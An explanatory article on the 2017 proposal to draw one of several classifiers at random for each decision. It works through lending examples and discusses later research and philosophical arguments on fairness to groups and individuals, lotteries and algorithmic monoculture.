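# Nina Grgić-Hlača on fairness, diversity and randomness in algorithmic decisions

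## What did the 2017 paper propose, and why?

Algorithmic decision making is the use of a computed rule to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a court releases them before trial. The rule usually comes from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to records of past cases. Some of these rules treated women or ethnic minorities worse than other people, and researchers began studying algorithmic fairness in response. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) write in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* that researchers in this field mostly define criteria of fairness and then train algorithms to satisfy them.

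In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (June 2017), Nina Grgić-Hlača, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Krishna Gummadi and Adrian Weller asked whether something valuable is lost when a single rule, even a fair one, decides all the cases that many people used to decide, each a little differently. They suggested keeping several different rules and drawing one at random for each person.

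Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and Gummadi worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, while Weller is a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge. An undated biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes Grgić-Hlača as a doctoral student at the software institute and the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, advised by Gummadi and Christoph Engel, with an earlier degree in information science and philosophy from Zagreb. Lima and colleagues still listed her at both institutes in May 2025. The second institute has since changed its name and direction. Engel retired, his legal department closed, and in January 2026 the remaining economists announced the new name, the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics, in the institute's *New Name, New Focus* (2026).

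The 2017 paper is short, and its authors presented it that August in Halifax, Canada, at the fourth Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, according to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems project page, *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. Weller's page, *Adrian Weller*, lists it as a refereed workshop paper. The authors call their findings preliminary and illustrate them with small constructed examples. They ran no experiment on real data, so the paper can show what a random mix of rules can do, but it doesn't estimate how often the rules that banks or courts actually use would behave that way.

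### Judges by lot

The authors start from the practice in many courts of assigning incoming cases to judges at random, so that each case has an equal chance of coming before each judge or panel. One judge may be hard on drug offences and another may give great weight to a steady job, so two defendants with much the same record can receive different sentences. Random assignment does not remove those differences, but it means that neither defendant was worse placed than the other when the case came in, and that nobody could pick the judge.

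If one algorithm replaces the judges, it applies the same rule to everybody. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give two real examples. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. The Polish government's system for profiling the unemployed sorted jobseekers into categories that determined what help they could get. Using one rule makes decisions more consistent, since people with the same record get the same score wherever they live and whoever is on duty. But if the rule undervalues something about a person, that person has no chance of a different assessment.

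COMPAS fits the argument only in part. Its scores inform bail and sentencing decisions, but a judge still makes them. A defendant before a randomly assigned judge therefore keeps some of the old variety, minus whatever is lost when judges defer to the same score. The question Grgić-Hlača and her coauthors raise applies in full when the rule makes the decision itself. They analyze that case, in which a single learned rule replaces many humans in a yes-or-no decision.

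### What "fair" means here

A *classifier* is a rule that gives each person a yes or a no. Its *features* are the pieces of information it uses, such as income or the number of prior offences. A *sensitive attribute* is a group membership, such as gender or race, that the decision should not depend on.

Suppose a lender has eight applicants and three candidate classifiers. (This example is invented and does not come from the paper.) The income rule accepts anyone who earns at least 30,000 a year. The payments rule accepts anyone with at most one missed payment. The strict rule accepts anyone who earns at least 20,000 a year and has no missed payments. The "would repay" column shows who deserves the loan, which a real lender could not know in advance.

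| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Would repay | Income rule | Payments rule | Strict rule | Chance under the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (woman) | 45 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Bea (woman) | 32 | 2 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| Cora (woman) | 24 | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Dina (woman) | 18 | 3 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Emil (man) | 50 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |
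| Finn (man) | 38 | 4 | no | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| Gus (man) | 22 | 1 | no | no | yes | no | 0.3 |
| Hugo (man) | 15 | 0 | no | no | yes | no | 0.3 |

*Equality of treatment* holds when the decision about a person does not depend on the sensitive attribute. All three rules satisfy it because none of them uses gender. If Bea were a man with the same income and the same two missed payments, every decision about her would be the same. Lima and colleagues used the same idea in 2025, when they described a "fair" algorithm to participants as one that was equally likely to recommend people regardless of their demographic group.

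A rule that doesn't use gender can still produce very different outcomes for women and men, because their incomes and payment records may differ. *Equality of impact* therefore compares how often each group receives the good outcome. The result depends on which people are counted, and the 2017 paper uses three rates.

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of a whole group that is accepted. The income rule accepts two of the four women, Ana and Bea, and two of the four men, Emil and Finn, so the groups are equal on this measure.

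The true positive rate is the share of deserving applicants whom the rule accepts. Three of the women would repay, and the income rule accepts all of them except Cora, so the women's rate is 67 percent. Only one of the men would repay, and he gets his loan, so the men's rate is 100 percent. By this measure, the same decisions are unfair to women.

The positive predictive value instead measures the share of accepted people who deserved to be accepted. Both of the accepted women would repay, but only one of the two accepted men would. A gap like this suggests that the women had to be better risks than the men to be accepted.

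None of these measures is the single correct one. A perfect classifier would accept exactly the four people who would repay. Its true positive rate and positive predictive value would be 100 percent in both groups, but it would accept three women and one man. Lima and colleagues point out that many of the field's criteria are incompatible. The choice depends partly on how far one trusts the records. The acceptance rate doesn't use the "would repay" column, which is an advantage if past prejudice has distorted the data behind it, while the other two rates depend on that column being accurate.

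Until then the group had tried to make a single classifier meet such conditions. In April 2017 Zafar and Gummadi, with Isabel Valera and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, presented two papers on training classifiers under fairness constraints. The June paper uses the same kind of measures but applies them to something other than a single classifier.

### How the draw works

The proposed system is a *random ensemble*, a set of *M* classifiers in which each classifier *j* has a fixed probability *p*(*j*) of being chosen, with the probabilities adding up to one. For each person's case, the system draws one classifier according to these probabilities, independently of every other draw, and its decision is final. A court with *M* judges and blind assignment is the special case in which every *p*(*j*) equals 1/*M*. The probabilities can also be unequal, so a lender could use its most trusted classifier more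 often than the rest.

Say the lender draws the income rule with probability 0.5, the payments rule with probability 0.3 and the strict rule with probability 0.2. Cora gets a loan if the draw produces the payments rule or the strict rule, and the chance of that is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Emil gets one under the income rule or the payments rule, which makes 0.8. In general, if *C*ⱼ(*x*) stands for 1 when classifier *j* accepts person *x* and for 0 when it does not, then

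P(accept *x*) = Σⱼ *p*(*j*) · *C*ⱼ(*x*)

which is to say that a person's chance is the total probability of the classifiers that would accept them.

The authors point out in a footnote that this gives a second way to run the same system. Instead of drawing a classifier, the lender could add up the probabilities for each applicant and toss a coin weighted accordingly. Cora would get a fair coin and Emil one that comes up yes eight times in ten. The results would be statistically identical, but they might be harder to explain to a disappointed applicant. If the draw gives Bea the payments rule, the lender can tell her that she had two missed payments and that the rule allows one, but after a coin toss it would have no such reason to give her.

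All three rules accept Ana and reject Dina, so the random draw cannot change either result. The draw matters only when the classifiers disagree about a person, and how random that person's result is depends on how the weight is divided between the rules that accept them and the rules that reject them. An ensemble whose classifiers agreed on everyone would act exactly like a single classifier.

Machine learning engineers already combine classifiers routinely, usually by majority vote. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mention voting but don't analyze it. Voting gives the eight applicants quite different results from the draw. A majority of the three rules accepts Ana, Cora and Emil and rejects everybody else. Bea and Cora each had a chance of one half under the draw, but under voting Cora is certain to get her loan and Bea is certain to be refused. Gus and Hugo, who had three chances in ten, now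 have none. However varied its members, a fixed panel that votes in a fixed way is one more deterministic classifier. Like COMPAS, and unlike a courthouse full of judges, it gives the same person the same answer every time.

Voting's advantage is accuracy. In the example, the majority gets seven of the eight applicants right, while the income rule and the strict rule get six each and the payments rule gets five. The draw gets 5.7 right on average, which is the weighted average of its members' scores. Because a random ensemble's expected accuracy is always such an average, it cannot exceed that of its best member. Any case for drawing has to rest on something else, such as its effects on groups or what it offers the individual.

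### One draw for each person, or one for everybody

Drawing a classifier separately for each applicant keeps their outcomes independent. If a lender instead drew one classifier and applied it to all eight applicants, each person's chance would be the same, because the formula does not depend on anybody else's draw, but all eight outcomes would depend on a single draw.

Only the income rule accepts Bea, and only the other two rules accept Cora. If a single draw picks the rule for everybody, exactly one of the two women always gets a loan. With separate draws, both get loans a quarter of the time and neither does a quarter of the time. The strict rule accepts none of the four men, so a single draw leaves them all without a loan one time in five. With separate draws, that happens only if all four draw rules that reject them, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5 percent.

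These cases show the difference between *fairness before the draw*, meaning equal chances while the classifier is still unknown, and *fairness after the draw*, meaning equal results once it has decided. Before the draw, the women and men in the example have nearly equal chances, averaging 50 percent for the women and 47.5 percent for the men. If the lender then draws the strict rule for everybody, half the women get loans and none of the men do.

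For large groups, separate draws make the two kinds of fairness nearly coincide. With eight thousand applicants in the same proportions, chance differences between draws would mostly cancel out, and the shares of women and men with loans would be very near 50 and 47.5 percent. A single draw for everybody gives no such assurance, however large the group, because the one classifier drawn then decides every application. This is a good reason to define the ensemble with an independent draw for each person, as the 2017 paper does.

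Nothing cancels out for a single applicant. Bea and Cora would both repay a loan, and before the draw they have the same chance of getting one. Even with separate draws, only one of them gets a loan half of the time.

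## Can a random mix of classifiers be fair to groups when its members are not?

In the lender's example, women had an average chance of 50 percent under the draw and men had 47.5 percent. The same figures come out if one starts from the rules instead of the applicants. Each of the three rules accepts half of the women, so any mix of them does too. For the men, the income, payments and strict rules accept 50, 75 and 0 percent, and weighting these by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 47.5. Under a random ensemble, a group's expected acceptance rate is always an average of this kind:

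rate(group) = Σⱼ *p*(*j*) · rateⱼ(group)

Here rateⱼ is the group's rate under classifier *j* alone. Most of the results about groups in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* follow from this formula.

### Fair members

If every classifier accepts women and men at equal rates, the ensemble does too, because its acceptance rate for each group is the average of the classifiers' rates for that group. The same holds for true positive rates, which are calculated only over people who deserve to be accepted. The ensemble also preserves equality of treatment. If changing a person's gender never changes any classifier's answer, it cannot change the answer of the randomly chosen classifier.

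The argument fails for positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who should be accepted, because each classifier accepts different people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note this but give no example. A simple example has two groups of 100 people and two classifiers, C1 and C2, with an equal chance of being used. In both groups, 90 percent of the people C1 accepts should be accepted, compared with 50 percent for C2, so each classifier is fair by this measure. But C1 accepts mostly people from group A and C2 mostly people from group B, so the mix has a higher positive predictive value for group A.

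| | Accepted from A | Deserving among them | Accepted from B | Deserving among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| C2 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Even draw, on average | 50 | 43 | 50 | 27 |

The ensemble's positive predictive value is 43/50, or 0.86, for group A and 27/50, or 0.54, for group B. The values differ because nine in ten of the people accepted from A came through the more careful classifier, while nine in ten of those from B came through the less careful one. Judged by acceptance rates, however, the same ensemble is fair. Each classifier accepts 90 people from one group and 10 from the other, but the mix accepts 50 from each.

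A designer can prevent this problem with the stricter requirement that every classifier also accept the two groups at equal rates. Each classifier then accounts for the same share of accepted people in both groups, so if the classifiers have equal predictive values across the groups, the mix does too.

### Unfair members

Call the women's acceptance rate minus the men's the *gap*. Since both rates are weighted averages, the gap is one too:

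gap = Σⱼ *p*(*j*) · gapⱼ

The lender's income rule has a gap of zero, the payments rule has a gap of −25 percentage points, and the strict rule has a gap of +50. The original weights leave a gap of 2.5 points in favor of women. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the gap would be zero, even though two of the three rules are unfair on their own.

The 2017 paper illustrates this with two classifiers that do not use gender. C1 accepts two-thirds of the women and none of the men, and C2 accepts one-third of the men and none of the women. If the system picks C1 with probability 1/3 and C2 with probability 2/3, it accepts women at a rate of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 and men at a rate of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The caption under the paper's drawing swaps the two groups, which doesn't affect the principle. The drawing also includes a third classifier that accepts 22 percent of each group by itself, so the lender could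 get equal rates here without choosing at random.

The gaps can cancel only if they point in opposite directions. If every available classifier accepts men more often than women, every mix of them will as well. This could easily happen with classifiers trained on the same prejudiced records, and somebody would then have to build one that accepts women more often. A method that Alekh Agarwal and others published in 2018 does this as part of the training. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) explains that the method trains a sequence of classifiers with changing penalties for different mistakes, then picks one at random for each prediction. The changing penalties push successive classifiers in different directions, so the mix can meet a fairness condition that individual classifiers in it do not.

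The cancellation also depends on drawing a classifier at random. If C1 and C2 instead voted with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, C2 would win every vote, so no woman would get a yes. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, explain why this problem is general. A weighted vote makes at most twice as many errors as a random draw with the same weights, but this limit does not extend to the difference between two groups' rates. A small gap under the draw therefore does not guarantee a small gap under the vote.

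Combining several classifiers in a weighted vote can sometimes reduce bias as well. Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, proves bounds under which the classifiers' biases may cancel, as their errors often do. Whether they cancel depends on the voting margins, meaning how decisively the classifiers agree.

### When each member decides by gender

The example for equality of treatment is more extreme, with gender as the only feature. C1 accepts every woman and refuses every man, while C2 accepts every man and refuses every woman. Neither satisfies equality of treatment. Choosing between them with equal probability gives everyone a 50% chance of acceptance, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues consider this ensemble fair because its decisions do not depend on gender.

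One objection is that whichever classifier is drawn decides by gender. A woman who draws C2 is refused because she is a woman, and a man with the same draw would have been accepted. Bastian and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two equally likely classifiers each have the largest possible gap between the groups, but the mix has a gap of zero. They warn that a random classifier's score may therefore not represent its actual fairness, so they turn to fixed classifiers.

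Bian proposes measuring the share of people whose decision changes when only their sensitive attribute changes, which would detect the problem. C1 and C2 both score 100 percent, the worst possible, so whichever classifier decides a case has the worst score, no matter how even the odds were beforehand.

The reply is that everyone's chances are equal before the draw, and if each person gets a separate draw, the results in a large group will be nearly equal too. One could even replace the two classifiers with a fair coin toss, regardless of gender, without changing anyone's chances.

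That reply is good enough for group rates, but less satisfactory for a woman who asks why the lender refused her. If C2 decided her case, the true reason is her gender, whereas a coin toss would have made it bad luck. And if a coin gives the same chances without refusing anyone because of gender, the lender has no reason to use C1 and C2. The objection is weaker against the example with rates of 2/9, where no classifier uses gender, although a woman who draws C2 there still has no chance.

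### Accuracy

A fairness condition often reduces accuracy, because the most accurate classifier may not meet it. A random ensemble is only as accurate as its average member, but it can be more accurate than any single fair classifier if it mixes accurate classifiers that are unfair individually but fair together.

The 2017 paper shows this with a single score that has opposite meanings for women and men. In one layout that fits its numbers, there are equal numbers of women and men, with women's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and men's between 1 and 2. The lower-scoring half of the women and the higher-scoring half of the men deserve a yes. Each permitted classifier has one cut-off and accepts everyone on one side of it.

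A cut-off anywhere between the two ends of the scale gives the groups different acceptance rates. A rule that accepts scores below 0.7, for instance, accepts 70 percent of the women and none of the men. The only fair choices are to accept everybody or nobody, and each is correct for half the people.

Suppose C1 accepts scores below 0.5 and C2 accepts scores above 1.5. C1 is right about all the women and the undeserving half of the men, so it is 75 percent accurate overall. C2 is equally accurate, with the groups reversed. Choosing between them at random with equal probability accepts a quarter of each group on average and is still 75 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for the best fair single classifier. Even without a fairness condition, no single cut-off exceeds 75 percent, so fairness does not reduce accuracy in this example.

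The gain from mixing depends on allowing each classifier only one cut-off. A rule that accepts scores either below 0.5 or above 1.5 takes exactly the deserving half of each group, so it is fair and always correct, and it doesn't use gender. The same two classifiers produce this rule if anyone accepted by either one is accepted. Choosing between the two classifiers at random refuses each deserving person half the time.

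A lender may have good reason to insist on one cut-off, such as ensuring that a better score never hurts an applicant or keeping the rule simple enough to explain in a sentence. But the example compares a random mix of very simple rules with a fixed rule that must be equally simple, and most machine learning models are more complex.

The result also doesn't need much diversity. Two classifiers are always enough to get the most accurate mix with a zero gap on one measure, by a standard result in linear programming. The paper's opening argument about courts concerned the loss of many different decision makers, and a mix of two rules is much less diverse than such a group.

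### Does the gain survive if any rule is allowed?

A random mix of classifiers can be fair to groups when its members are not. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example in which a fixed rule may make any decision for each kind of record and may even use group membership. Scaled to eight applicants, their example has four people in group A with identical records, three of whom would repay. The other four are in group D. Two of them share a good record, and one of those two would repay. The other two have a poor record, and neither would repay.

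A fixed rule must treat identical records in the same group alike, so it accepts either all of group A or none of it. To have equal acceptance rates, it must then do the same with group D. Whether it accepts everyone or no one, it makes four mistakes in eight decisions. A random classifier can accept each person in group A with probability one half, and in group D accept the two people with the good record and refuse the other two. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of one half, and the expected number of mistakes falls to three.

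This repeats the 2017 construction. Flipping the coin is equivalent to choosing with equal probability between a rule that accepts everyone in group A and one that accepts no one in it. Both rules treat group D the same way. The first rule favors A by 50 points, and the second favors D by the same amount.

Agarwal and Deshpande also prove that, when acceptance rates must be equal, the best random classifier ranks the people in each group by how likely they are to deserve a yes and accepts the same top share of both groups. It decides at random only when a group's cutoff falls among people with the same likelihood, and then only for those people. When error rates must be equal instead, the share accepted can differ between the groups. In both cases the expected error is a convex function of the chosen rate, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall, and the best rate is easy to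 find. The proofs assume that the designer knows the true probabilities and may use group membership.

This theorem also indicates that the gain should be small when the records are so detailed that few people tie at the cut, because a coin toss would then decide few cases. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) similarly finds that, for performance measures in general, random thresholds can systematically outperform fixed ones only when the probabilities of deserving a yes cluster at particular values instead of spreading continuously.

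Fairness research already included random classifiers before 2017. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, list a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others among those whose solutions are random. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues claimed only that they knew of no earlier fairness work on how randomness in *ensembles* could help.

### Taking the randomness out again

Some later work tries to keep the group rates of a random classifier without the random draw. Wu and colleagues want to remove the draw because it may give the same person different answers on different occasions, and because anyone who can try repeatedly will eventually find a mistake.

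Wu and colleagues examine a method that Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan proposed in 2019. It computes a threshold from each person's record, using a formula that scrambles the record so thoroughly that the threshold looks random. The person gets a yes if their chance of a yes under the original classifier reaches the threshold. The same record always gets the same answer, and the overall rates stay close to the original ones. But two people with nearly identical records get unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues prove that in bad cases the resulting rule treats similar people about as differently as separate coin tosses would.

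A single random threshold for everybody avoids this, since people with similar chances then usually fall on the same side of it, but it makes the overall rates depend more on one draw. The paper's method scrambles records so that similar ones tend to get the same threshold. It comes close to the better result both in treating similar people alike and in keeping the overall rates stable.

In the example with scores from 0 to 2, the even draw gives every deserving person a one-half chance of being accepted and everyone else no chance. Applying a common threshold below one half to these chances accepts exactly the deserving people, as the perfect rule with two cut-offs does. A threshold above one half refuses everybody. Both thresholds give the groups equal outcomes, but only the first is useful to a lender.

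### Results on real data

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares random classifiers with fixed versions of them on four datasets, requiring nearly equal rates. The table gives the results for the method that builds fairness into training. "Bias" is how far the rates still are from equal, so lower is better.

| Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, fixed (%) | Bias, random | Bias, fixed |
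|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | Gender | 82.82 | 82.74 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 |
| ENEM: exam score band in Brazil | Race | 29.58 | 29.45 | 0.0187 | 0.0293 |
| ACSIncome: income band | Race | 46.99 | 47.13 | 0.0259 | 0.0332 |
| CelebA: smile and nose size in photos | Age | 71.51 | 72.41 | 0.0160 | 0.0169 |

The accuracies differ by less than one percentage point on all four datasets, and the random version has less bias on three of them, most clearly on the Brazilian exam data. These are averages of three runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Zhang and colleagues also found similarly small differences with a method that adjusts a model after training, but that comparison is weak evidence because the method's random classifier is already nearly fixed. None of these differences is close to the jump from 50 to 75 percent in the constructed example.

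Bastian and colleagues found larger differences with simpler classifiers, each of which applied a single cut-off to one feature. They compared a random classifier built from these with a fixed vote derived from it. The fixed vote made fewer errors but had a larger gap in acceptance rates on the Adult data with gender as the sensitive attribute, on court records of reoffending from the COMPAS investigation, and on US medical spending data with race. They think removing the randomness probably caused this, but the fixed vote also went through extra adjustments after training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Their main contribution is to bound how large the gap could be among people outside the training data. Any mix that relies on cancellation needs something like this, because weights that cancel the gaps in old records may not cancel them for new applicants.

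Ordinary ensembles can help disadvantaged groups without choosing a classifier at random. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that combining neural networks improved performance for the worst-off group, even when the networks differed only in their starting values or in the order of their training data. Choosing one network at random would lose that benefit, because each group would then get only the average of the networks' accuracies for that group.

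Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measured the practical drawbacks of a lottery in a setting close to the 2017 proposal. They used Swiss records of unemployed people to simulate giving job-search help to the quarter most likely to stay out of work for a year. For each type of model, they trained 11 versions on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got help automatically, and the remaining places went by a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected each person.

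With random forests, a common type of model, the lottery distributed 32 percent of the places among 15 percent of the people. The share of recipients who stayed unemployed for a year fell from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. With single decision trees, which disagreed far more, the lottery distributed 74 percent of the places, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent. The experiment did not test whether the lottery made the results more equal between groups.

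## Is it fairer to an individual to be judged by a classifier drawn at random?

Equal acceptance rates for women and men do not determine which women and which men are accepted. In the last example in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, two classifiers, C1 and C2, each accept half the men and half the women, so both satisfy equality of impact. Both accept the same men, but C2 accepts exactly the women C1 refuses. If one of the two is drawn at random with equal probability, every woman has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, while each man's chance is either 100 percent or zero.

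Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the draw could be considered fairer than either classifier alone, because C1 and C2 each determine in advance which women will succeed. Measures that compare groups cannot detect this difference, since the acceptance rate is 50 percent for women and men in all three cases. They call for new measures of *distributional fairness*, or how evenly the chance of a good outcome is spread within a group, but don't give a formula.

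### Do the women deserve equal chances?

The argument is most convincing if all the women deserve a yes equally, which the example doesn't establish. Suppose instead that the women C1 accepts would all repay a loan and the others would not. C1 is then right about every woman, and the draw moves half of the loans from women who would repay to women who wouldn't. The men's all-or-nothing chances might also be right, if the half who always get a yes are the half who deserve it.

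A useful measure must therefore account for what people deserve. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) proposed one. Grgić-Hlača and her three co-authors on the 2017 paper all worked on it. The measure assigns each person a benefit of 1 for getting the outcome they deserve, 2 for an undeserved yes and 0 for an undeserved no, then applies an index that economists use for income inequality. The version in the paper's worked example is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of the average benefit.

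Applied to the women in the 2017 example, the index gives these values, where zero means no inequality:

| Who deserves a yes | C1 alone | C2 alone | Even draw, average benefits | Even draw, actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the women | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the women C1 accepts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The last column assumes a large group with a separate draw for each woman. If all the women are deserving, the draw removes the inequality in their chances but none of the inequality in their results, since half of them still go without. If only the women C1 accepts are deserving, the draw is worse than C1 by either measure. So the case for the draw depends on who is deserving and on whether a chance is worth anything to someone who loses.

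The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues found that methods designed to remove the between-group part sometimes addressed only a small fraction of the total, and could increase the within-group part enough to increase total inequality. This supports the 2017 paper's criticism of group measures, but it doesn't show that a random draw is the remedy.

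### Applicants near a cut-off

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make two further points in favor of drawing a classifier at random. A hypothetical lender illustrates both. It scores applicants out of 100 and draws with equal probability from three classifiers, which have cut-offs of 50, 60 and 70.

With a single cut-off of 60, an applicant who scores 59 is rejected and one who scores 61 is accepted. Under the draw, the first passes only the lowest cut-off and has a 1/3 chance of acceptance, while the second passes two and has a 2/3 chance. This fits the common idea that similar people should get similar outcomes. The draw also adds smaller jumps at 50 and 70, but with many cut-offs close together the chances would rise almost smoothly.

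However, the draw smooths only the chances, because each applicant still either gets a loan or doesn't. If the lender draws separately for these two applicants, they get different results five times in nine. One time in nine, the applicant with 59 gets a loan and the one with 61 doesn't. Even two applicants who both score 61 get different results four times in nine, which can't happen with a single cut-off.

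The other point is about gaming, where an applicant raises her score without becoming a better risk. With a single cut-off, she needs to reach 60. Under the draw, she needs to learn all the cut-offs and how often the lender uses each, and she must reach 70 to be certain of a loan. But an honest applicant with a score of 65, who was certain of a loan under the single cut-off, is now refused a third of the time. And an applicant with 45 can now get a one-third chance of a loan by gaming five points, whereas before she needed fifteen to have any chance.

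Classifiers that measure different things would be a better defense against gaming than several cut-offs on one score. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss a model in which gaming one test raises only that test's score, while real improvement raises every score a little, so having many tests favors real improvement. They reply that an applicant might still do best by picking one firm and gaming its test. That reply has less force here, because the lender draws the classifier and the applicant can't choose it. But they also note that averaging several algorithms' scores can discourage gaming, and this doesn't require a random draw.

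### Lotteries and claims

The 2017 paper doesn't explain why having had a chance should matter to someone who ends up with nothing. Jain and colleagues, who build on its proposal, take their explanation from the philosopher John Broome. For Broome, a person has a *claim* to a good when fairness requires giving it to her, for example because she needs or merits it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser at least a "surrogate satisfaction", because her claim got her a chance at the kidney.

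Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims require equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. The lottery should therefore be weighted by the strength of each claim. If three patients with claims of strength 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 needed the same kidney, their chances would be 45, 30 and 25 percent. If there were a second kidney, the hospital would hold another weighted lottery between the two remaining patients.

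A random ensemble gives people chances that match the strength of their claims only if its classifiers are good enough. In the eight-applicant example from the start, Bea would repay her loan and Finn would not, yet both had a chance of one half. The ensemble also doesn't control how many people succeed. If the lender draws a classifier separately for each applicant, it makes 3.9 loans on average but could make anywhere from one to seven. Jain and colleagues consider a fixed number of places, so their lotteries stop when the places run out.

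Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that a weighted lottery can produce a terrible result. In Jain and colleagues' version, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99 percent chance of surviving with it while the other has a 1 percent chance. The lottery would give the kidney to the second patient one time in a hundred, which is hard to see as fair. Jain and colleagues respond by giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery for the rest among people near the margin. In one simulation, this kind of lottery lowered expected utility, measured as the share of places that go to people who turn out to be suitable, by 2 percent. When there were more than two decision makers, it reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20 percent.

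Hedden and Raghavan question the weighted lottery. They point out that Broome offers no argument for it beyond its plausibility, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a lottery can be further from the ideal than a fixed rule. If two candidates should have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving the job to the first outright comes closer to those chances than tossing a fair coin. This is a serious problem for an even draw between classifiers of uneven quality. It matters less when the classifiers are about equally good and the people they disagree about have similar claims.

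The argument also has a limited scope. Jain and colleagues think randomizing outcomes in criminal justice would be unfair, because defendants aren't competing for a scarce good and each is entitled to an accurate judgment. That is a difficulty for a proposal that started from courts. Judges already disagree and nobody knows how to prevent it, so assigning them at random is a way to cope. But a court that built several classifiers in order to draw one at random would be adding disagreement on purpose.

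### Rejection by every decision maker

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, start from a less demanding view of what decision makers owe people. They call a decision arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision maker's own aims badly, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. In their view, an isolated decision like that is foolish but doesn't wrong the applicant, because the employer has no duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently. An employer can still wrong an applicant by breaking a promise about its criteria or by discriminating by race. Criminal justice is also an exception, because courts have a duty to be accurate.

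They think the moral position changes when many employers use the same algorithm, because a person it misjudges is then shut out of much of the job market, and that exclusion needs a justification whether or not the algorithm is arbitrary. Their remedy is the 2017 random ensemble. They imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are qualified. One classifier finds all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate one finds all ten except Alice. This is an example of *model multiplicity*, in which several models are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. If five employers each pick one of the two at random with equal probability, the chance that Juan gets no interview is 1 in 32.

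On this view, the wrong lies in the pattern of decisions, so a lender that uses one classifier for all its applicants wrongs nobody by doing so, as long as other lenders decide differently. The 2017 paper compares one classifier with one ensemble and doesn't consider other decision makers.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Very few people applied to different employers that shared a model, so identical models at different employers explain little of the pattern.

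It is less clear how much of this is error. The chance figure is calculated as if applicants were interchangeable, so real differences in ability would also push repeated rejections above it. The paper compares its data with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where repeated rejections were close to the chance rate. But the researchers designed those applications to be about equally appealing, so one would expect less repetition.

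The same study has a more encouraging result for random draws. When the authors ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Choosing one of the 495 models at random, with equal odds, would therefore give every applicant at least about a one-in-ten chance of being recommended, but it would mean judging people with models meant for other jobs.

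Drawing a model at random cannot help people whom every model wrongly rejects. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care program with limited places, using many models of nearly equal quality. Depending on how they generated the models, between 10 and 30 percent of the qualified patients did not get a place under any of them.

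Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without jobs. Using different algorithms only changes who goes without. A candidate who narrowly loses at one firm may be the next firm's first choice, even if both use the same ranking. This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm excludes more people, but it leaves open whether the same people should go without every time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen much, since a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that two firms with different rankings can leave the same person jobless year after year. The objection seems weaker for loans, where one borrower's success needn't prevent another's.

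### Alternatives to a draw

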